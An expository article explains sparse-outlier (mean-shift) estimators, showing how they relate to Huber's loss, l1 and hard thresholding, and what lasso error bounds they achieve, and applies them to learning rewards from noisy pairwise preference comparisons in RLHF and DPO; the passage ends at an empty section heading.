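# Sparse-outlier estimators and robust learning from pairwise comparisons

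## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and wrong labels

A sparse-outlier estimator is a statistical method for fitting a model to data when a small part of the data is wrong. It gives every observation an extra parameter, penalises these parameters so that most of them stay at zero, and fits them together with the quantities of interest. Statisticians have long used it in linear regression. More recently, researchers have applied it to training language models, where the data are people's judgments of which of two responses is better, and some of those judgments are wrong.

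Comparisons of this kind are much older than language models. They arise when two chess players meet or a taster picks one of two wines. The usual model for them is the Bradley-Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952.

### Two models of choice

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item i a score r_i, which can be any real number, and sets

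P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns a score difference into a probability. If item i has score 3 and item j has score 1, the difference is 2 and i wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), about 88%. Equal scores give an even chance, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%.

The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so data cannot determine the overall level. Statisticians fix it by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero, which leaves k − 1 free parameters for k items. Data can determine the scale, because doubling every score turns a difference of 2 into 4 and raises the probability from 88% to 98%. With language models, people compare only responses to the same prompt (the request put to the model). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference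 Optimization* that adding a different constant for each prompt therefore also leaves every preference probability unchanged.

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to rankings of three or more items. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a sequence of choices, first the best of all the items, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step the probability of picking item i is e^(r_i) divided by the sum of e^(r_j) over the items still available, and the probability of the whole ranking is the product of these probabilities. Suppose items A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0. A comes first with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1), about 67%. B then beats C with probability 2.72/(2.72 + 1), about 73%. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 49%. With only two items, the model is the same as Bradley-Terry. The model assumes Luce's axiom,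 which states that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on which other items are available.

Many developers split each ranking into pairs instead of fitting a Plackett-Luce model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. According to *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), both methods converge to the correct reward when the reward is linear and the rankings follow Plackett-Luce, but the full ranking model uses the data more efficiently. The choice also affects how mistakes are counted, because a contractor who carelessly ranks the worst of nine responses first produces one wrong ranking but eight wrong pairs.

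### Fitting the scores

The standard way to find the scores is maximum likelihood: take the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. For one comparison, let the margin m be the score of the item that the label names as preferred, minus the score of the other item. The margin is positive when the model agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees. The label has probability σ(m), and maximising the product of these probabilities over all n comparisons is the same as minimising the sum of the losses

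−log σ(m).

The loss is 0.13 for a label with margin 2 and 2.13 for a label with margin −2, and it grows by roughly one for each further unit of disagreement. The size of the loss's slope, which measures how strongly a comparison influences the scores, is 0.12 at margin 2 and 0.88 at margin −2. Labels that the model contradicts therefore have the most influence, which is useful when the model is wrong but a problem when the label is wrong.

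This is logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. For a comparison of i with j, the covariates (the recorded inputs of the regression) form a vector with +1 in place i, −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere, and the regression coefficients are the scores. A reward model replaces the list of scores with a function r(x, y), usually a neural network, that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number. The function can therefore score responses that nobody has compared. The loss stays the same, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training of a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences.

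In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit such a reward model to comparisons of a language model's responses and then adjust the language model by trial and error so that its responses earn a high predicted reward. A penalty with weight β keeps the adjusted model close to its starting point, the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without the separate reward model. For any reward, they show, the best language model π under that penalty satisfies

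r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term is hard to compute, but it is a constant that cancels when one score is subtracted from another. DPO can therefore replace the score with β log(π/π_ref), compute the margin m from the language model's probabilities, and minimise the same loss, −log σ(m). A wrong label can affect DPO in the same way as it affects a reward model, except that in DPO it acts directly on the language model.

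### Four things called noise

People who work on preference data use "noise" to mean at least four different things, and a method that handles one may not help with another.

**Randomness that the model already contains.** When the true scores differ by 2, the worse item gets 12% of the labels under the Bradley-Terry model. About 119 of 1,000 such comparisons will therefore have margin −2, even if none is corrupt. Over a whole dataset the share of reversed labels can be much larger. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with 300,000 labels drawn from the model and with no other corruption, in which 33.6% differed from the label that the higher score would have given. The paper calls this preference noise, a name that makes it easy to confuse with error. For maximum likelihood these reversals are not errors, because their frequency is what distinguishes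 a score difference of 2 from one of 5.

**Random flips at a fixed rate.** Here somebody, or something, reverses each label with the same probability ε, whatever the items. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write the probability that the label favours i over j as

(1 − ε)σ(r_i − r_j) + εσ(r_j − r_i).

The difference from the model's own randomness shows at large score differences, where the model's reversals die out and the flips do not. By arithmetic from the two formulas:

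| True score difference | Labels against the better item, Bradley-Terry alone | With 10% random flips added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 11% |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on fitting rewards to human comparisons, includes such a floor in its model. Because raters still make mistakes however obvious the right answer is, the model assumes a 10% chance that the rater answers uniformly at random, which amounts to a 5% flip rate. Such flips are fairly harmless if we know ε, because we can correct the loss for them on average.

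*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that errors fall at random. It assumes that a small number o of the n labels carry a bias, which can have either sign, is fixed in advance and may be malicious. The rest follow the Bradley-Terry model. The damage then depends on where the errors fall. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are spread at random, they slightly weaken the evidence on every item. But if one item appears in only 150 comparisons, all 100 errors can fall on that item and move it from the top of the list to the bottom, and averaging over the other 9,900 labels does not help. Sparse-outlier estimators address this case.

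**Corrupted covariates.** The label may be right while the record of what was compared is wrong, for example because a processing fault cut off one of the responses or filed the preference under another prompt. In ordinary regression this is a harder problem than a wrong outcome. A wrong outcome tends to leave a large gap between data and fit, whereas a wrong input that lies far from all the others can pull the fit towards itself until hardly any gap remains. In comparisons the two problems partly overlap, because a record that swaps the two items is indistinguishable from a flipped label, although one that names a third item is distinguishable. The second and third kinds of noise above count as label corruption only to the extent that the items are recorded correctly.

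It is hard to tell from the data whether a label was flipped or reflects ordinary noise in the comparison. Suppose that the true scores are known, that they differ by 2, and that a label goes against the better item. If 10% of all labels are flipped, Bayes' rule gives a 45% chance that this one is; if 1% are flipped, the chance is 7%. Disagreement with even a perfect model is therefore not proof of corruption. At a difference of 5 and a flip rate of 10%, the chance rises to 94%, so a suspected flip is worth acting on only when the scores are far apart. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give a lower bound on the error in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. If a label is as likely to be reversed as not, the best possible test based on that one label still errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|), where m is the score difference. This is 12% at a difference of 2.

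Agreement rates between annotators don't show how many labels are mistakes either. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but the remaining disagreements need not be mistakes. Two people who answer independently, exactly as the Bradley-Terry model prescribes, agree only 79% of the time at a score difference of 2, and about as often as the contractors did at a difference of 1.6. Some evidence suggests that part of real disagreement is oversight. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), another OpenAI study, reports that its researchers agreed on about 80% of even the easiest comparisons, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion also makes people conform, so the gap probably overstates the share of plain mistakes. The same study found that filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate, as one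 would expect if many of the suspicious labels were honest.

A comparison is "wrong" here only relative to a model with one score per item. A person can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without making a mistake, but no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit then gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, with the most weight on the pairs that occur most often in the data. They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. Some comparisons will look like outliers in such a fit even if people made them carefully.

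### The ℓ1 penalty and error rates

If only o of the n labels are corrupt, then a list of n corrections, one per label, is sparse, with only o entries that need to differ from zero. Nobody knows in advance which entries those are, and trying every subset is impractical for large n. The usual solution is an ℓ1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the absolute values of the corrections to the loss. The penalty is convex, meaning any local minimum is also a global one, and it sets many corrections to exactly zero.

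A one-number example shows why the ℓ1 penalty sets small values to exactly zero. Choose a to minimise ½(y − a)² + λ|a|, with λ = 1. If y is 0.5, moving a away from zero reduces the squared error by at most 0.5 per unit and raises the penalty by 1 per unit, so a stays at zero. If y is 3, the squared error term falls faster than the penalty rises until a reaches 2. A squared penalty, ½a² in place of |a|, would give 0.25 and 1.5, because it shrinks every nonzero value but makes none exactly zero. The ℓ1 penalty also shrinks large values, which is why the estimate here is 2 when the data pointed to 3. Non-convex penalties that stop growing for large values avoid this shrinkage but don't guarantee a single minimum.

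Statisticians compare estimators by their error rates, which describe how the error falls as data accumulate. Besides n and o, the rates involve d, the number of free parameters of interest. For clean labels, Bukharin and colleagues adapt a result of Zhu and colleagues to give a rate of d/n for maximum likelihood. The error here is the squared error in the score difference, averaged over the comparisons in the data. Four times as many comparisons cut this squared error to a quarter and the typical error to a half. Rates leave out constant factors, which can be enormous when the scores are large.

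The effect of wrong labels on the error rate depends on how they arise. When labels are flipped at random at a known rate ε, Chowdhury and colleagues obtain an error (not squared) of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε) for a corrected version of DPO whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters. The flips multiply the error by 1.25 at ε = 0.1 and by 5 at ε = 0.4, but it still goes to zero as n grows. Arbitrary errors add a second term that grows with o/n, the fraction of wrong labels, and more data will not remove this term if the wrong labels increase in proportion. The guarantee of Bukharin and colleagues therefore requires o to grow more slowly than n. For example, going from 100 wrong labels in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million would fit this requirement, but a steady 1% would not.

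## One extra parameter per observation

Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear regression, minimises the sum of the squared residuals (the gaps between observed and fitted values). The slope of a square grows with the residual, so a single value far from the rest can pull the whole fit towards it. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber studied the simplest case of this problem, estimating one central value from n measurements. He assumed that most measurements follow a normal distribution but that a fraction ε comes from an unknown distribution.

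Even a small ε does damage. In a common model of this kind, according to the survey *Robust Estimation*, the mean has an efficiency of only about 70% at ε = 0.1, which means that it needs roughly ten observations to do what the best estimator does with seven. Huber looked for the estimator whose variance is smallest in the worst case, and found that it minimises the sum of

ρ(r) = ½r² if |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − ½k² if |r| > k.

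This loss is quadratic near zero and linear beyond the cutoff k. The best cutoff depends on the contamination rate ε. It is about 1.9 noise standard deviations for 1% contamination and 1.1 for 10%. The estimate approaches the mean as k grows and the median as k shrinks to zero. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, treats Huber's paper as the founding work of robust statistics.

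### From shifts to Huber's loss

The mean-shift model keeps the squared loss and adds one unknown per observation:

y = Xβ + δ + noise.

Here y holds the n observed outcomes, row x_i of the matrix X holds the covariates of observation i, and β holds the d coefficients of interest. The shift δ_i is zero if observation i is clean. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, start from an older test for a single suspicious observation, which adds a parameter for that observation and checks whether that parameter is nonzero. When there are several outliers, the test can miss one because the others distort the fit and make it look normal, which is called masking. In the opposite error, swamping, outliers distort the fit so much that good observations look like outliers.

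Giving every observation its own shift avoids having to guess which one to test. But it also leaves n + d unknowns for n observations, and setting β = 0 and δ = y would fit any data perfectly. The ℓ1 penalty rules this out by putting a price on the shifts. The estimator minimises

½ Σ (y_i − x_i·β − δ_i)² + λ Σ |δ_i|

over β and δ together. The result turns out to be Huber's estimator, and the proof takes only a few lines.

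If we hold β fixed and write r for the residual y_i − x_i·β, each shift appears in only one term, ½(r − δ)² + λ|δ|, so we can minimise over each shift separately. This is the earlier one-number example of the ℓ1 penalty with r in place of y, so the best shift is zero when |r| ≤ λ. When r is above λ, the derivative δ − r + λ is zero at δ = r − λ, which is the best shift. When r is below −λ, the best shift is r + λ by the same argument. This rule is called soft thresholding.

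Substituting the best shift back into the objective gives two cases. If |r| ≤ λ, the shift is zero and the loss is ½r². If |r| > λ, the shift absorbs all but λ of the residual. The remaining residual contributes ½λ² and the penalty on the shift contributes λ(|r| − λ), for a total of λ|r| − ½λ². This is Huber's loss with k = λ, so minimising over β gives exactly Huber's estimate.

Gannaz (2006) made early use of this connection in *Robust Estimation and Wavelet Thresholding in Partial Linear Models*. It still holds when the noise level is estimated at the same time, as She and Owen show. Dalalyan and Thompson (2019) apply it with a second ℓ1 penalty, on β, in *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator*. Because of this connection, the ℓ1 shifts make the coefficients no more robust than Huber's loss does, but they also give an explicit list of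 suspected outliers, with an estimated size for each.

### Five numbers

Take the measurements 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 10, with λ = 1. Their mean is 2.84, which is far from all five. Huber's estimate μ makes the residuals sum to zero after we cut each one off at ±1. The first four measurements add up to 4.2 and the fifth residual is cut off at 1, so 4.2 − 4μ + 1 = 0 and μ = 1.3. The last measurement has a residual of 8.7 and a fitted shift of 7.7. The other four shifts are zero.

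The penalty has removed most of the bad measurement's effect. If the last measurement were 1,000 instead of 10, the mean would rise to 200.84, but Huber's estimate would stay at 1.3 and the fitted shift would grow to 997.7. However, the mean of the four good measurements is 1.05, so an error of 0.25 remains. The shift is too small by λ, so the bad measurement still counts as 2.3 in the fit.

This remaining error is the ℓ1 bias. With o outliers on the same side, it equals λo/(n − o) as long as no clean residual exceeds λ. A second measurement of 10 would double it to 0.5, and a measurement of −8 would cancel it. Huber's optimality result assumes symmetric contamination, in which errors of the two signs balance on average, but malicious or systematic errors may not.

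Lowering λ reduces the bias but flags more good data. At λ = 0.1 the estimate for the five numbers is 1.1, close to 1.05, but the good measurement of 0.9 now also gets a shift. With normal noise and 1,000 clean observations, a popular cutoff of 2.5 standard deviations flags about 12 of them. She and Owen therefore point to √(2 log n) standard deviations, a value from earlier work on thresholding, which is 3.7 for n = 1,000 and flags hardly any. But if 50 of the 1,000 are outliers on one side, a cutoff of 3.7 gives Huber's estimate a bias of about 0.2 standard deviations, about six times its random error. Under the ℓ1 penalty, λ sets both how large a residual must be to get flagged and how much influence an outlier keeps, and no single value is good for both.

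### Penalties that stop growing

We can separate the two roles by using a fixed penalty of ½λ² for any non-zero shift, whatever its size. The loss is then ½r² if we leave an observation alone and ½λ² if we shift it by its full residual, so shifting reduces the loss only if |r| > λ. This is hard thresholding, and the resulting loss is the smaller of ½r² and ½λ². In the five-number example, the shift becomes 8.95 and the estimate becomes 1.05, exactly what we would get by deleting the outlier.

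She and Owen prove a general version of this link. Let Θ(r) be the shift that a thresholding rule assigns to a residual r, and let ψ(r) = r − Θ(r) be what remains. For any such rule, the fitted β solves Σ ψ(r_i)x_i = 0, which makes it an M-estimate with influence function ψ. "M-estimator" is Huber's name for an estimator that minimises a sum of some function of the residuals. Under soft thresholding, ψ rises to λ and stays there. Under hard thresholding, it drops to zero beyond λ, so a large outlier has no influence. Tukey's bisquare, an older robust method, also has a ψ that returns to zero, and so corresponds to a non-convex penalty.

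No convex loss can reproduce this, because the slope of a convex function never falls as the residual grows, so a larger residual pulls on the fit at least as hard as a smaller one. Bellec (2020) notes in *Out-of-sample error estimation for M-estimators with convex penalty* that a convex loss typically has to grow linearly to be robust, and linear growth is the slowest that convexity allows.

### Outliers at extreme covariates

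The bias in the five-number example is small enough to tolerate. In regression, the ℓ1 penalty can fail much more badly, because an observation's pull is ψ(r_i) times its covariates x_i, and Huber's loss limits only ψ.

Suppose we fit a line through the origin, and the true slope is 0. Ten correct observations at x = 1 all have y = 0, and one wrong observation at x = 100 has y = 100. With λ = 1, each correct observation can pull on the slope with a force of at most 1, but the wrong one can pull with a force of up to 100. The fitted slope is 0.999. The wrong observation then has a residual of only 0.1, too small to receive a shift, while the line misses each correct observation by almost 1. Lowering λ does not help, because it reduces all these limits in the same proportion. A better algorithm would not help either, because the ℓ1 objective is lower at the wrong slope (about 5) than at the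 true one (99.5). With hard thresholding, the objective is about 5 at the wrong slope and reaches its minimum of 0.5 at the true one.

She and Owen show the same failure on a standard test set of 75 artificial observations by Hawkins, Bradu and Kass. Observations 1 to 10 are outliers with a shift of 10, and observations 11 to 14 are correct but have extreme covariates. The ℓ1 version gave shifts between −7.6 and −9.7 to the four correct observations and none to the ten outliers. Varying λ did not fix this. Hard thresholding found all ten outliers, with shifts between 9.7 and 10.8, and gave no other observation a shift.

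Huber's regression estimate has a breakdown point of zero, meaning that an arbitrarily small fraction of bad observations can ruin it if their covariates and outcomes can take any values. Any guarantee for the ℓ1 version must therefore include a condition on the covariates. Dalalyan and Thompson prove that the ℓ1 version's error rate is close to the best possible when the covariates are well spread and only the outcomes are corrupt.

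### An algorithm and its tests

She and Owen's algorithm starts from a preliminary robust fit, computes the residuals and thresholds them to get the shifts. It then subtracts the shifts from y, refits β by ordinary least squares, and repeats until the shifts stop changing. Neither the thresholding nor the refit can increase the objective. The soft and hard versions differ only in the thresholding rule. Each round takes little computation because the algorithm does the matrix factorisation behind the least-squares fit only once. With 1,000 observations, the hard version took two or three times as many rounds as iteratively reweighted least squares, the usual algorithm for M-estimates, but ran about ten times faster.

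They chose λ with a version of the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs the quality of the fit against the number of non-zero shifts. They compared the tuned hard version with four established robust methods in simulations with 1,000 observations, repeating each setting 100 times. All outliers had the same shift. The table gives the average share of outliers that each method missed with 200 outliers and 15 covariates.

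| Method | Missed, ordinary covariates | Missed, most extreme covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Hard thresholding | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Gervini–Yohai one-step estimator | 12.7% | 24.1% |
| MM-estimator | 11.9% | 96.0% |
| S1S estimator | 34.3% | 100% |
| Least trimmed squares | 66.3% | 100% |

But hard thresholding also flagged 2.1% of the good observations, about 17 out of 800, more than any other method. With only 10 outliers, the gaps were much smaller. In the extreme-covariate setting, hard thresholding found all ten in 92% of the runs and least trimmed squares in 86%.

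These results are more informative about finding outliers than about estimating β, because all five methods had small errors in the coefficients, although hard thresholding and the Gervini–Yohai estimator did best. The rival methods used a different rule to decide which residuals were large enough to flag, so part of hard thresholding's advantage may come from the choice of λ. The simulations did not include the ℓ1 version, so the case against it rests on the Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data and on She and Owen's remark that it hardly works on any benchmark in the outlier literature.

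### The price of a non-convex penalty

A non-convex objective can have several local minima, and the algorithm may stop at a bad one. This happens even with the five numbers. If hard thresholding with λ = 1 starts from the mean, 2.84, all five residuals are larger than 1, so every measurement receives a full shift. The corrected values then all equal 2.84, and the algorithm stops where it began, with an objective of 2.5. If it starts from the median, 1.1, only the last measurement gets a shift, and the estimate settles at the right answer, 1.05, where the objective is 0.525. The ℓ1 version reaches 1.3 from either start.

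The preliminary robust fit is therefore an important part of the method. The most robust fits take computing time that grows exponentially with the number of covariates, and 15 covariates is already a lot. For larger problems, She and Owen recommend a faster procedure by Peña and Yohai, whose robustness lacks the same theoretical support. If the preliminary fit fails, the later steps may or may not correct it. Hard thresholding did solve the Hawkins, Bradu and Kass problem when started with all shifts at zero, but they warn against expecting this in general.

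She and Owen also propose a compromise between the two penalties, a rule that leaves small residuals alone and removes a fixed proportion of each large one, which suits mild outliers. Kong, Bondell and Wu (2018), in *Fully Efficient Robust Estimation, Outlier Detection and Variable Selection via Penalized Regression*, propose another, an adaptive penalty on the shifts. A remedy that takes less computation is to run the ℓ1 version first, note which shifts are non-zero, and refit without penalising those. For the five numbers this gives 1.05. Refitting removes the bias but cannot correct a wrong list of outliers. On the Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data, it would discard the four correct observations and keep the ten bad ones.

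### Error correction

Engineers reached a similar estimator while working on error correction. To protect a message of d numbers against errors, a sender transmits n > d combinations of them, given by the coding matrix A. Some of the received values are completely wrong. Earlier work had shown that minimising the sum of absolute residuals recovers the message exactly if the wrong values are few enough, however large the errors are. *Highly Robust Error Correction by Convex Programming* (Candès and Randall, 2006) also allows small noise in all the received values. Its method splits the received data into a coded message, noise of limited size and gross errors, and chooses the split that minimises the sum of the absolute values of the gross errors.

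Candès and Randall prove that the error in the message is at most the error without gross errors plus a constant times the noise level. For a random coding matrix, this holds with high probability even if a fixed fraction of the values, which depends on d/n, is wrong. In their experiments, with n = 512, d = 256 and 10% of the values wrong, the typical error was 35% to 39% larger than without gross errors. Those figures include a refit, which they added because the ℓ1 step underestimates the gross errors, just as it underestimated the shift of the 10.

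This is consistent with a breakdown point of zero because the two results assume different covariates. The sender can choose a coding matrix in which no small group of rows has much more influence than the rest, but with observational data nobody makes that choice. Comparisons have covariates of only +1, −1 and 0, so none is extreme in size, but an item that appears in a single comparison is still a problem. In a linear model, least squares gives the item whatever score fits that comparison exactly, which leaves no residual for a shift to absorb.

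## How small the error gets in linear regression

When only the responses are corrupt and the covariates are well spread, the ℓ1 estimator's error is the error that clean data would give plus a term proportional to o/n, the fraction of wrong responses. Proofs from before 2019 gave only √(o/n) for the second term, which is ten times as large if 100 of 10,000 responses are wrong. Both results come from treating the shifts in the corrupt responses as extra regression coefficients.

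### The augmented lasso

The lasso is least squares with an ℓ1 penalty on the coefficients. It suits problems with many covariates, possibly more than there are observations, of which only a few matter. Let s be the number of non-zero coefficients among the d in β. With shifts added, and with the loss averaged over the observations, the estimator minimises

(1/2n) Σ (y_i − x_i·β − δ_i)² + (λ/n) Σ |δ_i| + μ Σ |β_j|,

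where μ is the penalty on the coefficients.

If we write each shift as δ_i = √n θ_i, the fitted values Xβ + δ become the matrix [X, √n I] times the stacked vector (β, θ), where I is the n × n identity matrix. The problem is then a lasso with n + d coefficients, at most s + o of them non-zero, so standard lasso software can solve it. The factor √n puts all the columns on the same scale, because a column of X with entries of size about 1 has length about √n and a column of I has length 1. With 10,000 observations, 100 covariates of which 5 matter, and 100 outliers, 105 of the 10,100 coefficients are non-zero.

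### A bound of order √(o/n)

*Robust Lasso with missing and grossly corrupted observations* (Nguyen and Tran, 2011) adapts the usual lasso proof to this matrix. Let v = β̂ − β be the error in the coefficients, u = θ̂ − θ the error in the rescaled shifts, and w the noise. Let ‖·‖ be the Euclidean length of a vector and ‖·‖₁ the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

The fit minimises the objective, so the objective at the fit cannot be higher than at the true values. Expanding the square turns this into the basic inequality:

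(1/2n)‖Xv + √n u‖² ≤ (1/n) w·(Xv + √n u) + μ(‖β‖₁ − ‖β̂‖₁) + (λ/√n)(‖θ‖₁ − ‖θ̂‖₁).

The left side measures how far the errors move the fitted values. Nguyen and Tran use large penalties to control the noise term on the right. They set λ to twice the largest noise value, and μ to at least twice the largest entry of Xᵀw/n in absolute value. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the largest of n values is about σ√(2 log n), so λ is about σ√(8 log n). For n = 10,000, λ is about 8.6σ, twice the cutoff that She and Owen suggest.

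With these penalties, the noise term can cancel at most half of the penalty terms. Let T be the set of non-zero coefficients and S the set of corrupted observations, with Tᶜ and Sᶜ for everything outside them. Because the left side of the basic inequality cannot be negative, the errors must satisfy

μ‖v_Tᶜ‖₁ + (λ/√n)‖u_Sᶜ‖₁ ≤ 3μ‖v_T‖₁ + 3(λ/√n)‖u_S‖₁.

The total error on the entries that should be zero is at most three times the total error on the s + o entries that should be nonzero. The pairs (v, u) with this property form a cone.

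The proof needs the cone because the squared loss is flat in some directions. With more unknowns than observations, we can change β by any v and cancel the effect with shifts of −Xv, and the fitted values stay the same. But if Xv spreads over all 10,000 observations, so do the cancelling shifts, which puts them outside the cone. Nguyen and Tran assume that the loss has curvature in every direction that remains, meaning that for some κ > 0

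(1/√n)‖Xv + √n u‖ ≥ κ(‖v‖ + ‖u‖) for all (v, u) in the cone.

They call this the extended restricted eigenvalue condition. For covariates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, they prove that it holds with high probability for κ = 1/(4√2), about 0.18, if n is at least a constant times s log d and o is at most a small constant times n/log n.

Combining the curvature condition with the basic inequality bounds κ²(‖v‖ + ‖u‖)² by 3μ‖v_T‖₁ + 3(λ/√n)‖u_S‖₁. The absolute values of s numbers add up to at most √s times their Euclidean length, and likewise for o numbers. Dividing through gives

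‖v‖ + ‖u‖ ≤ (3/κ²)(μ√s + λ√(o/n)),

which for normal noise is of order σ√(s log d/n) + σ√(o log n/n).

### Treating the shifts as a nuisance

This bound covers the coefficients and the shifts together, and for the shifts it is probably the best possible. The ℓ1 penalty shrinks the estimated shift of each large outlier by about λ. Together, o such errors have a Euclidean length of λ√o, or λ√(o/n) in the rescaled units. But most users only want β and don't need the exact shifts.

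Dalalyan and Thompson therefore use a bound of this kind only as a first step. They then hold the fitted shifts fixed and look at β alone. Given the shifts, β̂ is a lasso fit to the corrected responses y − δ̂, so it satisfies the lasso's optimality condition,

Xᵀ(y − Xβ̂ − δ̂)/n = μg,

where each entry of g lies between −1 and 1 and equals the sign of the coefficient if that coefficient is non-zero. The idea is easiest to see without the penalty on β and with uncorrelated covariates of variance 1, so that XᵀX/n = I. The condition then becomes

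β̂ − β = (1/n) Σ x_i w_i − (1/n) Σ x_i(δ̂_i − δ_i).

The first sum is the error of least squares on clean data. The second is the effect of the outliers, an average of the shift errors weighted by the covariates. If about o of the shift errors have size λ and the rest are small, this average is of order λo/n, which matches the bias in the five-number example.

The older proof gives √(o/n) because it uses only the Euclidean length of the shift errors. From the length alone, we can't rule out shift errors proportional to a column of X, whose effects on β would all add up. But a column of X spreads over all n observations, while the shift errors are concentrated on o of them.

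For normal covariates and noise, the full theorem bounds the typical prediction error on a new observation by a constant times

σ√(s log d/n) + σ(o log n)/n,

as long as s log d + o log n is at most a small fraction of n. The table compares the outlier terms for n = 10,000, leaving out σ, logarithms and constants.

| Wrong responses | Older bound, √(o/n) | Dalalyan and Thompson, o/n |
|---|---|---|
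| 10 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

In the example with 5 relevant covariates out of 100, the clean-data term √(s log d/n) is 0.048. By the same rough calculation, outliers dominate the older bound once there are more than 23 of them, but they dominate the newer bound only from about 480. With fewer than that, the newer bound has the same rate as with clean data.

Dalalyan and Thompson also ran a simulation with 1,000 observations, 100 covariates and up to 25% outliers. The root mean squared error grew linearly with the fraction of outliers. Raising that fraction from 5% to 20% quadruples the outliers' contribution to the error under the o/n law, but would only double it under a √(o/n) law.

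### Why o/n is a floor

Whatever the method, an adversary who controls a fraction of the data can cause an error of this order. In the simplest case, we estimate the centre of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and 1% of the measurements may be false. Two such distributions centred at 0 and at 0.025 share 99% of their probability. Whichever is the true one, the adversary can use the false 1% to supply what is missing from the other, so the data have the same distribution in both cases. Any estimator will therefore typically be wrong by at least 0.0125 in at least one of the cases, even with unlimited data.

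For sparse regression, Dalalyan and Thompson credit Chen, Gao and Ren (2016) with showing that the best possible rate is σ(√(s log(d/s)/n) + o/n). The first estimators to reach this rate were impractical to compute for large problems. A convex method also reaches it, up to logarithmic factors, which was a surprise because several negative results had suggested otherwise.

This optimality holds in Huber's contamination model, where the adversary may also corrupt covariates. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) assumes clean covariates and constructs a different estimator, whose rate improves as the tails get heavier, so a better rate than o/n may be possible in that model.

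### Transfer and incoherence

Dalalyan and Thompson state what they need from X as two conditions. For uncorrelated covariates of variance 1, the transfer principle is

‖Xv‖/√n ≥ a₁‖v‖ − a₂‖v‖₁ for every v.

It requires that any change in a few coefficients changes the fitted values noticeably. Without it, even clean data would not determine β. The incoherence property is

|u·Xv|/√n ≤ b₁‖v‖‖u‖ + b₂‖v‖₁‖u‖ + b₃‖v‖‖u‖₁ for every v and u.

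It limits how closely a sparse set of shifts can align with the effect of a change in β. For normal covariates, a₁ is close to 1 in large samples, and the other four constants shrink at the rate 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. If u consists of o equal shifts, its sum of absolute values is √o times its Euclidean length, so the b₃ term limits the alignment between shifts and fitted values to roughly √(o/n), or 10% for 100 outliers in 10,000 observations.

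The case X = √n I shows why something like this is necessary. There are as many coefficients as observations, and each coefficient affects only one response:

y_i = √n β_i + √n θ_i + noise.

The data determine only the sum β_i + θ_i. Even without noise, we cannot tell whether a response of 10√n comes from a coefficient of 10 or from a corrupted observation. If u and v both have a single 1 in place i, the left side of the formula equals 1, so b₁, b₂ and b₃ must add up to at least 1, however large n is. Less extreme data can also cause trouble, and comparisons come close to this extreme when an item appears only a few times.

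For normal covariates the inequalities hold for all u and v at once, so the adversary may look at the covariates and the noise before choosing which responses to corrupt. This freedom adds only a small factor to the error bound. *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) analyses Huber regression with SLOPE, a relative of the ℓ1 penalty that penalizes larger coefficients more heavily. Its bound contains an extra factor of √(log(n/o)) because it allows for every possible placement of the outliers. The factor is about 2.1 for 100 outliers in 10,000 observations, and it disappears if the outliers fall at random.

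### Outliers of any size

None of these bounds requires a limit on how wrong a corrupted response may be. A response that is off by 10 million gives the same bound as one that is off by 10, because the proof depends on the true shifts only through their number o and their positions.

This is because the squared error has the same curvature everywhere: its second derivative with respect to any residual is 1. The expansion behind the basic inequality is therefore exact, and the curvature condition depends on X, u and v but not on the starting point. Moving the shift of a corrupted response one unit away from its best value raises the squared error by ½, whether that best value is 10 or 10 million. For a loss that flattens out far from zero, the proof would have to account for the size of the true shifts.

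Dalalyan and Thompson's bound does not depend on how large the coefficients β are either. To identify exactly which responses are corrupt, however, Nguyen and Tran need every non-zero shift to exceed a minimum size, because a very small corruption looks like noise.

### From a rate to a number

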